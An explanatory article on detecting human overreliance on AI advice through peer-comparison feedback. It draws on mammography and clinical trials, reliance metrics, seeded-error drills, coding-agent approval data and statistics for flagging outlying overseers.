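# Peer-comparison feedback as a way to detect and correct overreliance on AI

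## Overreliance on AI and the idea of correcting it with peer comparison

Peer-comparison feedback is a way of changing professional practice by measuring how each member of a group works and showing them their results beside their colleagues'. Health services have used it for decades, for example on prescribing, laboratory tests and surgery. A newer proposal would apply it to overseers of artificial intelligence (AI), the people who review AI output and can accept, change or reject it. Overseers sometimes accept advice they should have rejected. The proposal is to measure how often each one does this, compare the figures, and tell those who defer too much.

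A radiologist who reads screening mammograms with an AI system is an overseer in this sense. The radiologist must assign each mammogram a category in BI-RADS, a standard scale for describing findings in breast images. The category helps doctors decide on the next step in care but is not a diagnosis, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. The software evaluates the image, displays a heatmap over it and suggests a category, and the radiologist looks at the same image and enters one. Agreeing with a correct suggestion is quick and harmless, but if the suggestion is wrong, the radiologist may be the last person able to catch the mistake before it affects the patient.

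The US health-research agency AHRQ describes this as a change in the clinician's role, from decision-maker to AI reviewer. The same change has happened in other occupations. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes how police in Durham, England, began using an algorithm in 2017 that sorted people into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the algorithm. An employee who approves or blocks the next step of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, has much the same job.

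### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

Overreliance means accepting wrong AI advice, and it is measured directly by the wrong-advice acceptance rate, the share of wrong recommendations that an overseer accepts. Underreliance means rejecting correct advice, and it is measured directly by the correct-advice rejection rate, the share of correct recommendations that an overseer rejects. A plain acceptance rate, the share of all recommendations that an overseer accepts, is easier to collect but much less informative, since anyone working with a good AI system should accept most of its output.

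Automation bias is the habit of following automated advice without checking it against other evidence. Overreliance is an outcome, and either can occur without the other. A radiologist who checks a suggestion carefully, but misreads the image and agrees with a wrong category, shows overreliance without automation bias. Another who accepts a hundred correct suggestions without checking them shows automation bias, but no overreliance until the system makes a mistake. People can also defer too much to human advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites an experiment in which researchers attributed the same wrong advice either to an AI system or to a human expert. Physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

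People also rely on AI too little. Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini describe clinicians' reliance on AI as miscalibrated in both directions, and the trade magazine Medical Economics reports that roughly three quarters of studies on "algorithm aversion" find people overriding algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts. A trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, may be an example of underreliance. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on difficult diagnostic cases and physicians without it 74%, while GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions or written poor prompts, but the trial did not test which. A programme that reduced overreliance by teaching people to distrust AI in general could easily cause underreliance.

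### How often overseers accept wrong advice

The best-known measurement comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Radiology*, May 2023), in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the system. Of the other 40 suggestions, 12 gave the wrong BI-RADS category.

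| Experience of readers | Number of readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, still misread over half of the cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong. Accuracy on these cases also varied among readers with similar experience, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points in the inexperienced group. Each reader saw only 12 such cases, so some of that spread must be due to chance.

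The 80% failure rate among inexperienced readers given wrong suggestions is an upper bound on how often they accepted wrong advice, because some may have rejected the suggestion and chosen another wrong category. When the suggestion was correct, any wrong rating meant the reader had departed from it, and readers at every level did so in about a fifth of those cases. The experiment is famous for showing overreliance, but it also recorded a good deal of underreliance in the same people.

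The study also used no AI; the researchers simulated the system and chose its suggestions themselves. Sánchez adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use and that no patient depended on the readings, so the study shows that radiologists are susceptible but doesn't estimate how often they go wrong at work. It is unclear whether the artificial setting raised or lowered their acceptance of wrong advice. Frequent errors ought to make radiologists suspicious and therefore less likely to accept wrong advice, whereas AHRQ warns that people monitor a system less closely when it rarely fails.

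*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues that used a vendor's actual software and a test set of 60 mammograms. Of the cancers the AI missed, readers found a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they worked with the AI. Where the AI raised a false alarm, they correctly cleared 21% of cases alone and 39% with the AI. The study had only ten readers, but it suggests that overreliance depends on the kind of error, since these readers coped with false alarms but trusted the software too much when it flagged nothing.

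Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's may not help much either. In a reader study covered in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, investigators shifted 30% of the AI's breast ratings by one category, enough to make them wrong but still plausible. Radiologists who saw the AI's rating before deciding followed it in 65 of 180 altered cases (36.1%). When the AI's rating appeared only after an initial reading, radiologists changed a correct first impression towards the wrong rating about as often (33.9%).

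Training is the obvious remedy for overreliance, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2026) reports a randomized trial of physicians who had already been trained. The researchers recruited 44 doctors from several medical institutions in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models (the technology behind chatbots) can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to work through six vignettes, short written descriptions of invented patients, with ChatGPT-4o's recommendations available. Half the doctors, chosen at random, got the unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

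Using the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, a summary from the journal's publisher. Three physicians then marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The marking scheme, set out in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify* (Akhtar et al., 2025), gave points for three plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported and opposed each of them, the final choice and sensible next steps.

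Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, while those who received some recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Scores on the final diagnosis alone were 90.5% and 76.1%. These averages probably understate the drop in scores on the misleading cases, because the second group received sound advice on half of its vignettes.

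The trial is strong evidence that trained, willing doctors remain vulnerable to AI errors. It doesn't show that training is useless because, as Sánchez points out, there was no untrained group to compare them with, and untrained doctors might have done worse. The main score graded the quality of the doctors' reasoning, not how many wrong recommendations each doctor accepted. Because the trial was randomized, the drop in scores can be attributed to the planted errors.

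If a course does not solve the problem, one option is to change what the overseer sees. A later trial with a similar design, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six vignettes. Half of them also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating that the researchers derived from three other language models. Those physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Whereas everyone sees the same warning while making a decision, peer comparison gives each person individual feedback afterwards. Medicine has long used this kind of feedback under another name.

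### Audit and feedback

Audit and feedback means measuring a professional's practice over a period and reporting the result to that person. Unlike an on-screen warning, it concerns a pattern rather than the case at hand. Ivers and Foy (2025) write in *Audit, Feedback, and Behaviour Change* that the reflection it aims to prompt is best done when the patient is not in front of the clinician. One of their early examples is an audit published in 1956 by the American epidemiologist Paul Lembcke. He compared surgeons within one hospital on major pelvic surgery and gave them the data, and the number of operations judged unjustified fell. Hundreds of randomized trials of audit and feedback have followed, with small to moderate effects on average.

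According to Ivers and Foy, the method assumes that someone can measure the relevant part of the work accurately and quickly, and that professionals who learn of a gap between their actual and desired performance will try to close it.

The second assumption draws on control theory, a psychological account of self-regulation. People compare their perception of how things stand with a goal, and change their behaviour until the two match. *Electronic audit and feedback intervention with action implementation toolbox*, a trial protocol from intensive care, applies this to physicians, who work on some part of their practice until the results reach the target. According to the protocol, people who face too large a gap, or do not know how to improve, may ignore the gap or lower the target.

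The loop depends on perceived performance, so it may never start without outside measurement. In *Health professionals’ perceptions about their clinical performance*, 72 intensive care professionals estimated their performance on four measures of pain management before they saw the data. They overestimated it in 53.8% of 288 observations and underestimated it in 13.5%. Someone overseeing AI is probably in a worse position to judge their own performance. A radiologist who agrees with a wrong suggestion usually gets no signal of the error, and the case feels the same as one where the suggestion was right.

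In *Clinical Performance Feedback Intervention Theory (CP-FIT)*, Brown, Gude and colleagues (2019) drew on 65 papers about how health professionals experience feedback, and concluded that it works as a cycle. Health professionals have to receive the feedback, understand it, accept it as true, decide to act on it and then do so. If any step fails, the process stops. It often stops because they don't accept the feedback. One physician in their material dismissed a result because it was based on an "incredibly tiny" number of patients.

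Peer comparison supplies the goal in the loop by showing a person's result beside those of colleagues. Whatever a result is compared with is called a comparator, which may be the average colleague, the best performers or a fixed standard. Colleagues are the usual choice. *Clinical performance comparators in audit and feedback* (Gude, Brown and colleagues, 2019) found that 60% of 146 trials used them. One good reason is that a figure alone, say 9 wrong recommendations accepted out of 20, is hard to interpret until the recipient learns that most colleagues accepted 4. Comparison also draws on competition and the wish to keep one's standing in a group, and the colleagues' results show that a better figure is possible.

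Gude and colleagues also collected reasons why peer comparison might backfire. People near the bottom may feel embarrassed and reject the feedback, and attention may shift from the task to the ranking. A comparison with the average also tells only about half of the recipients that they fall short, which is a problem when a whole group defers too much. In the mammography experiment, an inexperienced reader who rated a quarter of the misleading cases correctly would have been above average for that group, so a comparison with those peers would have been reassuring.

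### The proposal as a chain of claims

Applied to AI oversight, the case for peer comparison depends on four claims.

1. An organisation can measure overreliance person by person. For this it needs cases in which somebody knows that the AI was wrong. One source is the seeded error, a case with a known wrong recommendation, placed among real or test cases to see whether the overseer catches it.
2. The organisation can identify outliers. It has to separate overseers who defer more than their colleagues from those who had bad luck or a harder case mix, meaning differences in the kind and difficulty of cases that different people handle.
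3. Feedback changes what the outliers do. Once they know how they compare, they accept fewer wrong recommendations.
4. The change does more good than harm. The gain has to outweigh any rise in the rejection of correct advice, any manipulation of the figures, and any chilling effect, in which people give up sound use of AI for fear of being flagged.

Each claim depends on the ones before it. Persuasive feedback does harm if its figures single out the wrong people, and correctly identifying outliers is of little use if none of them change. The evidence is also uneven, because most randomized trials of feedback concern prescribing and other clinical routines rather than the review of AI output. The following sections examine the claims in order, starting with what to measure.

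## Choosing what to measure

The acceptance rate is easy to log, but it cannot identify overreliance. In an invented example, reviewers A and B handle the same 1,000 cases, and the AI is wrong in 50 of them. Each reviewer rejects 50 recommendations, so both have an acceptance rate of 95%. However, A rejects 40 wrong recommendations and 10 correct ones, while B rejects 5 wrong ones and 45 correct ones. In this example, rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right answer, and rejecting correct advice always leads to a wrong one.

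| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 of 50 (20%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 10 of 950 (1.1%) | 45 of 950 (4.7%) |
| Final errors | 20 | 90 |
| Final accuracy | 98% | 91% |

The AI alone would score 95%, so A raises accuracy by three percentage points and B lowers it by four. The change equals the number of wrong recommendations rejected minus the number of correct ones rejected, divided by the number of cases. Someone who rejected 50 recommendations at random would reject two or three wrong ones on average and score about 90.5%, so B's choices are barely better than chance.

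*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formalizes this distinction. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and accounts separately for the accuracy lost when the person fails to tell good recommendations from bad. By this definition, A and B rely on the AI equally, but B has trouble judging which recommendations to follow, so a warning to defer less could lower B's accuracy. If B responded by rejecting another 50 recommendations, chosen just as poorly, accuracy would fall from 91% to 87%.

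The acceptance rate is informative about overreliance only near the top of its range. If 950 of 1,000 recommendations are correct, a reviewer who accepts 990 must have accepted at least 40 wrong ones, but a reviewer who accepts 950 may have accepted none of the wrong ones or all 50.

Researchers often measure reliance on AI by how often people agree with it or switch to its answer. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people follow AI advice when it is correct and reject it when it is wrong. Eight reported how often participants agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. Raees and Papangelis point out that neither figure shows whether participants were right to agree or switch.

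### Approval rates for coding agents

Data from coding agents can help test what approval rates mean. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes and runs software, and in manual mode it asks the user for permission before it acts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

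The first figure could reflect either rubber-stamping or careful review. Anthropic suggests that many users click through by reflex, but it also acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If only one command in 100 deserved refusal, a perfectly careful user would approve 99%. The figure for plans is just as hard to interpret, because a user may turn down a sound plan to ask for something else.

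The 97% also leaves out many decisions, because commands that users have approved in advance produce no prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically approved some shell commands. About 62% of users had bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for such commands.

To find out whether people were reading the permission prompts, Anthropic needed a prompt it knew to be bad. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

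So 86% of the testers accepted the one recommendation they should have rejected. This is much better evidence of overreliance than the 97% approval rate, because the scorers knew the right answer. But the testers had no project of their own to protect, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic published the result to promote an automated replacement for manual approval. The experiment also could not have ranked the testers, because each saw only one dangerous command, and a careful person can miss one.

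Approving prompts is also only one way to oversee an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared users by experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions (a turn is one continuous stretch of the agent's work). Anthropic interprets this as users moving from checking each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. A peer comparison based on approval rates would make these experienced users look like the worst overseers in the company.

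Interruptions are no better as a score, because a person can interrupt an agent often without ever catching a mistake. When Anthropic had its model Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had already got enough help.

### Judging before seeing the advice

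The wrong-advice acceptance rate separates A from B, but it combines two kinds of failure. A radiologist may abandon a correct reading because the AI suggested another one. Or the radiologist may misread the scan, see the AI make the same mistake, and agree. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, count only the first as overreliance, because they define people as over-reliant when they try to follow AI advice on a problem they would solve better on their own.

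Feedback should reflect this difference. A radiologist who gives up correct readings needs to defend them better, but one who cannot see the tumour needs more practice at reading scans, and a message about deferring too much to AI would not help them.

Researchers tell the two apart by asking participants for a judgment before showing them the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses a four-outcome scheme of this kind that Schemmer and colleagues proposed.

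| Outcome | First judgment | AI advice | What the overseer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct self-reliance (CSR) | Right | Wrong | Keeps the first judgment |
| Overreliance (OR) | Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice |
| Correct AI reliance (CAIR) | Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice |
| Incorrect self-reliance (ISR) | Wrong | Right | Keeps the first judgment |

Two ratios summarise them:

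- Relative AI reliance = CAIR / (CAIR + ISR). Of the cases in which the overseer started out wrong and the AI was right, this is the share in which the overseer switched.
- Relative self-reliance = CSR / (CSR + OR). Of the cases in which the overseer started out right and the AI was wrong, this is the share in which the overseer held firm.

An ideal overseer scores 1 on both ratios. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse, so neither is much use alone.

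Suppose an overseer judges 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is wrong in 50 of them. Before seeing the AI's advice, the overseer is right 90% of the time, and the overseer's mistakes are independent of the AI's. The overseer is then initially right in 45 of the 50 cases where the AI is wrong, and initially wrong in 95 of the 950 where the AI is right. If the overseer keeps the correct answer in 18 of the 45, relative self-reliance is 0.4. If the overseer switches to the AI's answer in 76 of the 95, relative AI reliance is 0.8. This overseer usually accepts good advice but also gives up 60% of the correct judgments that the AI contradicts.

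In the other 860 cases, the first judgment and the advice agree, so it is impossible to infer anything about reliance from them. If a radiologist calls a scan clear, the AI agrees and the radiologist confirms, the final answer would have been the same whether the radiologist trusted the AI blindly, checked it carefully or ignored it. This is also true when both are wrong. Excluding these cases leaves a small sample. In the example, relative self-reliance depends on 45 cases out of 1,000, and fewer if people and AI tend to make mistakes on the same cases, so chance can easily distort one person's score.

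Researchers disagree about whether to exclude cases in which the person already held the AI's wrong answer before seeing it. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, ten of the 22 studies use an older approach, which counts every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance, whatever the person thought beforehand. Another ten use the four-outcome scheme. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues argue that the older kind of rate measures only agreement, because the user may have held the same opinion before the AI offered it. They are correct, but a missed cancer harms the patient even if the radiologist had also missed it before seeing the AI's advice. For a programme meant to stop AI errors from getting through, the wrong-advice acceptance rate is therefore the better main measure. The two ratios from the four-outcome scheme are better at explaining why someone's rate is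 high.

Researchers also use different terms for the same behaviour. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares several schemes. An overseer who switches from a wrong answer to correct AI advice shows "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another, so an organisation that borrows a published measure should check its formula rather than rely on its name. The four outcomes also work best for questions with two possible answers. On a scale with several categories, such as BI-RADS, a radiologist and an AI can choose different wrong categories. If the radiologist then switches to the AI's category, neither ratio includes that deference.

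### Finding out which advice was wrong

All of these measures except the plain acceptance rate require knowing when the AI was wrong. In everyday work nobody knows this, which is why an overseer is needed. There are four main ways around this problem.

| Method | Main cost | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|
| First judgment recorded before the advice | The overseer does the whole task unaided before the AI can help | People may cling to an answer once they have given it |
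| Seeded errors | Staff must design the errors and stop them from causing harm | Planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than natural ones |
| Blind second review | Another expert's time on every sampled case | The second expert's mistakes pass for the AI's |
| Later outcomes | Long delays | Nobody sees what the opposite decision would have led to |

**First judgments** help locate errors, though they don't establish who was right. When an overseer and an AI give different answers, at least one of them is mistaken. In the example above, checking only these disagreements reduces the cases to check from 1,000 to 140, but misses the five in which both were wrong.

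The method may also change the behaviour that it is meant to measure. In the six medical settings that Cabitza and colleagues studied, clinicians always answered before seeing the AI's opinion, and when it contradicted them they kept their own answer 72% of the time. Failing to take correct advice was a much bigger problem in these experiments than giving in to wrong advice. The radiologists in the well-known mammography experiment, who saw the suggestion along with the image, had the opposite problem. The tasks were too different to prove that the order was responsible, and the reader study that altered breast ratings found that radiologists followed wrong ratings about equally often in either order. But an organisation whose staff normally see the advice first should be wary of measuring them the other way round. (Researchers have also tried judging first as a remedy for overreliance, which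 is a separate use.)

A first judgment also doesn't stay independent of the AI forever. von Felten and colleagues had 46 people use an AI system to help distinguish colds, influenza and dengue fever, and noticed that repeated use could influence the answers people gave before seeing its advice. An overseer who has picked up the AI's habits will agree with it from the start, and the two ratios leave out cases of initial agreement.

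**Seeded errors** are mistakes that investigators deliberately put into the AI's output, so they know which answers are wrong. Hunter and colleagues call this a reliance drill and compare it to a phishing simulation, in which a company sends its own staff fake scam emails to see who falls for them. Investigators check whether the user notices the error and step in if the user doesn't. They can edit the output by hand or give the model a hidden instruction to mislead. In one demonstration, the language model GPT-4o Mini had to name the heart condition causing a particular sound in a breathless patient's chest. It usually gave the correct answer, a hole between the upper chambers of the heart. Under the hidden instruction, it named a narrowed valve instead and added a short, plausible explanation.

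The choice of error largely determines the result. The error has to be serious enough to matter and subtle enough that only someone who is checking will find it. Where speed is important, a small error may be acceptable, and a user who lets it through is not necessarily over-reliant. When there is no obvious threshold, Hunter and colleagues suggest planting errors of varying severity and then asking whether the organisation can tolerate the ones that nobody noticed.

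The type of error matters as much as its severity. In the eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, readers using AI found fewer of the cancers it had missed than they did when reading alone, but correctly dismissed more of its false alarms. Those readers would have scored well on a drill made up of false alarms and badly on one made up of missed cancers. Ideally, the planted errors should match the mistakes the AI actually makes, but an organisation can learn what those are only from one of the other methods.

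Hunter and colleagues also describe a trade-off between realism and safety. An unannounced drill during normal work shows most accurately how people behave, but if the investigators react too slowly, a patient may get the wrong treatment. A drill in a training environment is safe, but people may be more careful there. They suggest letting doctors suspend drills in an emergency, and they would never run one in live nuclear command and control. Anthropic avoided the trade-off in its experiment by changing only the words on the screen. A radiology department could come close to avoiding it by adding old scans with a known diagnosis to the day's list. Hunter and colleagues proposed drills but did not test them, so there is no evidence yet on how well they work in a hospital or how quickly staff learn to recognise them.

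**Blind second review** uses real cases and the AI's real mistakes. Another expert judges a sample of cases without seeing the AI's advice or the first overseer's decision. Most reviews will be of cases where nothing went wrong. With an AI that errs 5% of the time, 200 reviews will turn up about ten errors. Overreliance can only be found among the recommendations that overseers accepted, so reviewing only the rejected ones, which are already in dispute, would save effort but find no overreliance.

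Experts also make mistakes, and when AI errors are rare, even a few expert mistakes badly distort the result. Suppose the second expert is right 95% of the time and errs independently of the AI. Over A's 1,000 cases, the expert would correctly dispute 47 or 48 of the 50 wrong recommendations, but would also dispute 47 or 48 of the 950 correct ones, so half of the advice counted as wrong would be right. Because A rightly accepted nearly all of the correct advice, A's measured rate of accepting wrong advice would rise from 20% to about 59%, while B's would rise only from 90% to about 93%. The gap between A, a good overseer, and B, a poor one, would shrink by half, and A would appear to need correction. A third opinion on the 95 disputed cases would remove most of this error but would take more expert time.

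**Later outcomes** can settle some cases without another expert, but some errors take longer to surface than others. When a radiologist accepts an AI's false alarm, more tests usually expose the mistake fairly soon. When a radiologist accepts an AI's all-clear for a patient who has cancer, nobody orders more tests, and the cancer may go unnoticed until the next screening or until the patient has symptoms. A department that relied on early outcomes would therefore see the less dangerous kind of overreliance first. Some errors never surface. If police detain a suspect because an algorithm rated them high-risk, nobody can observe whether the suspect would have reoffended.

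Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, would put more weight on outcomes when people use chatbots. They suggest counting reliance on a chatbot as overreliance when the person doesn't get the result they wanted. This makes it possible to study questions without one correct answer, such as what career to choose, though the results may take weeks to appear. It would be an unfair way to judge individual staff, since good advice sometimes turns out badly and the overseer would take the blame.

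Unlike the other methods, seeded errors let an organisation compare colleagues on the same errors. It could use them for the main figure and run a small blind review of real cases to check that the seeded errors resemble the AI's own. It could then collect first judgments from the people who do badly, to see whether they are deferring too much or can't do the task.

### Cheap proxies

All four methods are expensive, and organisations will be tempted to use data they already have. Questionnaires about trust are the cheapest option, and many of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review included them or similar ratings. But they measure attitudes, which makes them a poor substitute for watching what people do. People can express great trust in a system merely because it tends to agree with them, and others rely on a system they don't much trust.

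Review time measures behaviour more directly. An employee who approves a 400-line change to a program in three seconds hasn't read it. Less extreme times are hard to interpret. An experienced radiologist may need only moments for an easy scan, and a slow reviewer may be confused, distracted or away from the desk. Fast approval of correct advice is also what an organisation hopes to gain from AI.

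The share of drafts that people send unedited has similar weaknesses. Hunter and colleagues give the example of doctors who use an AI assistant to draft replies to patients' emails, which they can edit or send unchanged. A high share of unedited drafts may mean that the doctors aren't reading them or that the drafts are good. An edit is also weak evidence that a doctor checked the whole draft, because the doctor may have corrected the greeting and missed an error in the dose.

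Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much people change a draft, for instance with normalised edit distance, which is the number of small edits needed to turn one text into another, adjusted for length. They also suggest comparing meaning sentence by sentence. These measures give more detail than recording only whether a draft was edited, but more editing is not always better. Changing "50 mg" to "5 mg" removes one character and could be the only correction that mattered, while a doctor who rewrites every paragraph in a warmer tone will score as highly independent. Planting a wrong dose in a few test drafts and counting how many doctors send it would be far more informative.

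Ibrahim and colleagues also recommend tracking whether people check a chatbot's answers by clicking on the sources it cites or asking follow-up questions. Someone who follows a great deal of advice and verifies almost none of it may be over-relying even if the advice has been correct so far. This measure comes closest to capturing automation bias, and every case provides some data, even when the AI was right. But people can check in ways that leave no trace, such as using what they already know, and they can click on a source without reading it.

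An organisation should check each of these proxies against known errors before counting it against anyone. Review time, for example, is a useful warning sign in a workplace only if overseers there who approve quickly also miss more seeded errors. Even a good proxy is safer to use for choosing cases for closer review than for ranking people.

### Does reliance miss what AI is useful for?

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that it is too narrow to judge clinical AI mainly by trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task, which they shorten to TRAP. They say all four are based on the assumption that a clinician receives an answer and either accepts or rejects it.

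They see four problems with this. Clinicians often use part of a recommendation, or take an idea from it, which is neither acceptance nor rejection. The AI's role in an experiment may differ from its role on a ward, where the advice might arrive as a bedside alert or after the doctor has entered an order. The experimental task may be only a fragment of the real one, so a wrong AI diagnosis that "misleads" a doctor in a study might, in practice, prompt an extra test that reveals the truth. And people find uses for AI that its designers did not plan, such as showing its explanation to a patient or justifying a decision to colleagues.

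*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), an earlier study led by Sivaraman, supports the first point. Clinicians tried an AI system that predicts the effects of different treatments. Those who found it most useful treated its output as additional evidence to weigh alongside their own assessment. If a doctor considers a recommended dose and settles on one between it and their original choice, logging the decision as either "accept" or "reject" will misdescribe it.

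Overreliance is harder to measure when the AI is a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a chatbot may give arguments for both sides of a question or reach a correct conclusion for bad reasons, and that its influence can build up over a long exchange with no single moment of decision. A user might also accept a chatbot's argument but reject its conclusion.

The objection is strong where advice is open-ended. It has much less force for a permission prompt, which the user must approve or deny, or for a BI-RADS category, which the radiologist must enter. It is also aimed mainly at people who want to know whether an AI system is valuable. A valuable system can still make errors that its users fail to catch, and those errors need to be counted. Sivaraman and colleagues would keep measures of reliance but make them more realistic, for example by letting radiologists write a diagnosis in free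 text as they would for a real patient. It therefore makes sense for a monitoring programme to score what the overseer finally did about the case. A doctor who doubts a wrong diagnosis enough to order the right test has caught the error, even without formally rejecting the advice.

Two sets of measures published in 2026 partly meet the objection. Campagner and colleagues want to measure influence, the AI's effect on a person's decision or their confidence in it, instead of agreement. Their influence index is the AI's agreement with the person's final decisions minus its agreement with their first decisions, so a person who agreed with the AI all along adds nothing to it. They applied this and other measures to more than 15,000 decisions by 330 clinicians. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but the influence index peaked at 0.27, for X-rays. For MRI scans, the main problem was stubbornness.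 When clinicians received correct advice after a wrong first answer, the odds that they would keep their answer were almost seven times the odds that they would change it.

Cabitza and colleagues propose a single score for appropriate reliance. It counts cases in which a person ends up right after the AI contradicts them, and cases in which the person reaches the right answer although both the person and the AI were wrong at first. To get some information from cases of agreement, it also counts a rise in confidence when both were right and a fall in confidence when both were wrong. The score is this total divided by the number of cases. The pooled score across their six medical settings was 28%, and scores for individual settings ranged from 17% for heart traces to 39% for spinal X-rays. They propose classing scores under 30% as poor and those under 20% as insufficient.

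The score can be low even when clinicians make no mistakes, so it is not an error rate. This result does not mean that clinicians relied on the AI wrongly 72% of the time. If a clinician is right, learns that the AI agrees and stays as confident as before, the case counts toward the total but not as appropriate reliance. Clinicians who were already fully confident cannot avoid this, because their confidence cannot rise. Suppose the overseer from the earlier example, who disagreed with the AI in 140 of 1,000 cases, resolved every disagreement correctly and never changed their answer or confidence in the other cases. Both of the older ratios would be a perfect 1, but the appropriate-reliance score would be 14%, which the scale classes as insufficient.

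Although scores in the study were low, AI advice raised average diagnostic accuracy, by 2 percentage points according to the paper's abstract and 3.5 according to its results. The score may still help a designer compare two versions of the same system on the same cases. It is a bad way to compare people, because a clinician who seldom disagrees with the AI, for whatever reason, will tend to score lower than one who often does. Like the influence index, it requires a definite answer before the advice, another after it, and a correct answer to compare them with. It therefore cannot capture the responses Sivaraman and colleagues have in mind, such as partly accepting a recommended dose or ordering an extra test.

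## Comparing overseers and deciding who is an outlier

An overseer's score on seeded errors depends on luck as well as skill. Someone who accepts 30% of wrong advice in the long run will accept 6 out of 20 seeded errors on average, but might accept 3 in one test and 9 in the next. This variation, called sampling error, will make some careful overseers look careless, so anyone comparing colleagues has to decide how bad a result must be before bad luck stops being a good explanation.

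### How many flags are false

Suppose an organisation has 200 overseers, of whom 190 accept 30% of wrong advice and 10 accept 60%. To find the 10, it gives everyone the same 20 seeded errors and flags anyone who accepts 11 or more. If each error is an independent trial, an overseer with a true rate of 60% has a 75.5% chance of being flagged, and one with a true rate of 30% has a 1.7% chance. The organisation should therefore expect to flag about 7.6 of the 10 outliers and 3.3 of the 190 typical overseers. With 10 seeded errors and a threshold of 7, it should expect to flag only 3.8 of the outliers, along with 2.0 typical overseers.

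National clinical audits of healthcare providers in England and Wales have standard names for thresholds like these. HQIP's *NCAPOP Outlier Guidance* (2025) defines an alert as a result more than two standard deviations from expected performance, and an alarm as one more than three away. A standard deviation here is the typical size of chance variation. The table applies both thresholds to the invented organisation, using the group's average as expected performance.

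| Seeded errors per overseer | Flag anyone who accepts | True flags (out of 10) | False flags (out of 190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 or more (alert) | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 11 or more (alert) | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| 40 | 19 or more (alert) | 9.6 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 13 or more (alarm) | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| 20, then 20 new ones | 11 or more both times | 5.7 | under 0.1 |

A longer test finds more of the real outliers without adding many false flags. A stricter threshold removes nearly all the false flags but misses more than half of the real outliers. Testing everyone twice and flagging only those who do badly both times is a reasonable compromise, though it finds fewer real outliers than one test with all 40 errors.

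An overseer who only just reaches the threshold is probably typical, which the table does not show. Of the overseers who accept exactly 11 of the 20 errors, about 1.6 will be real outliers and 2.3 will be typical. The share of flags that are false also rises as the number of real outliers falls, and the organisation cannot know that number in advance. If it had 2 real outliers instead of 10, the same test would produce about 1.5 true flags and 3.4 false ones.

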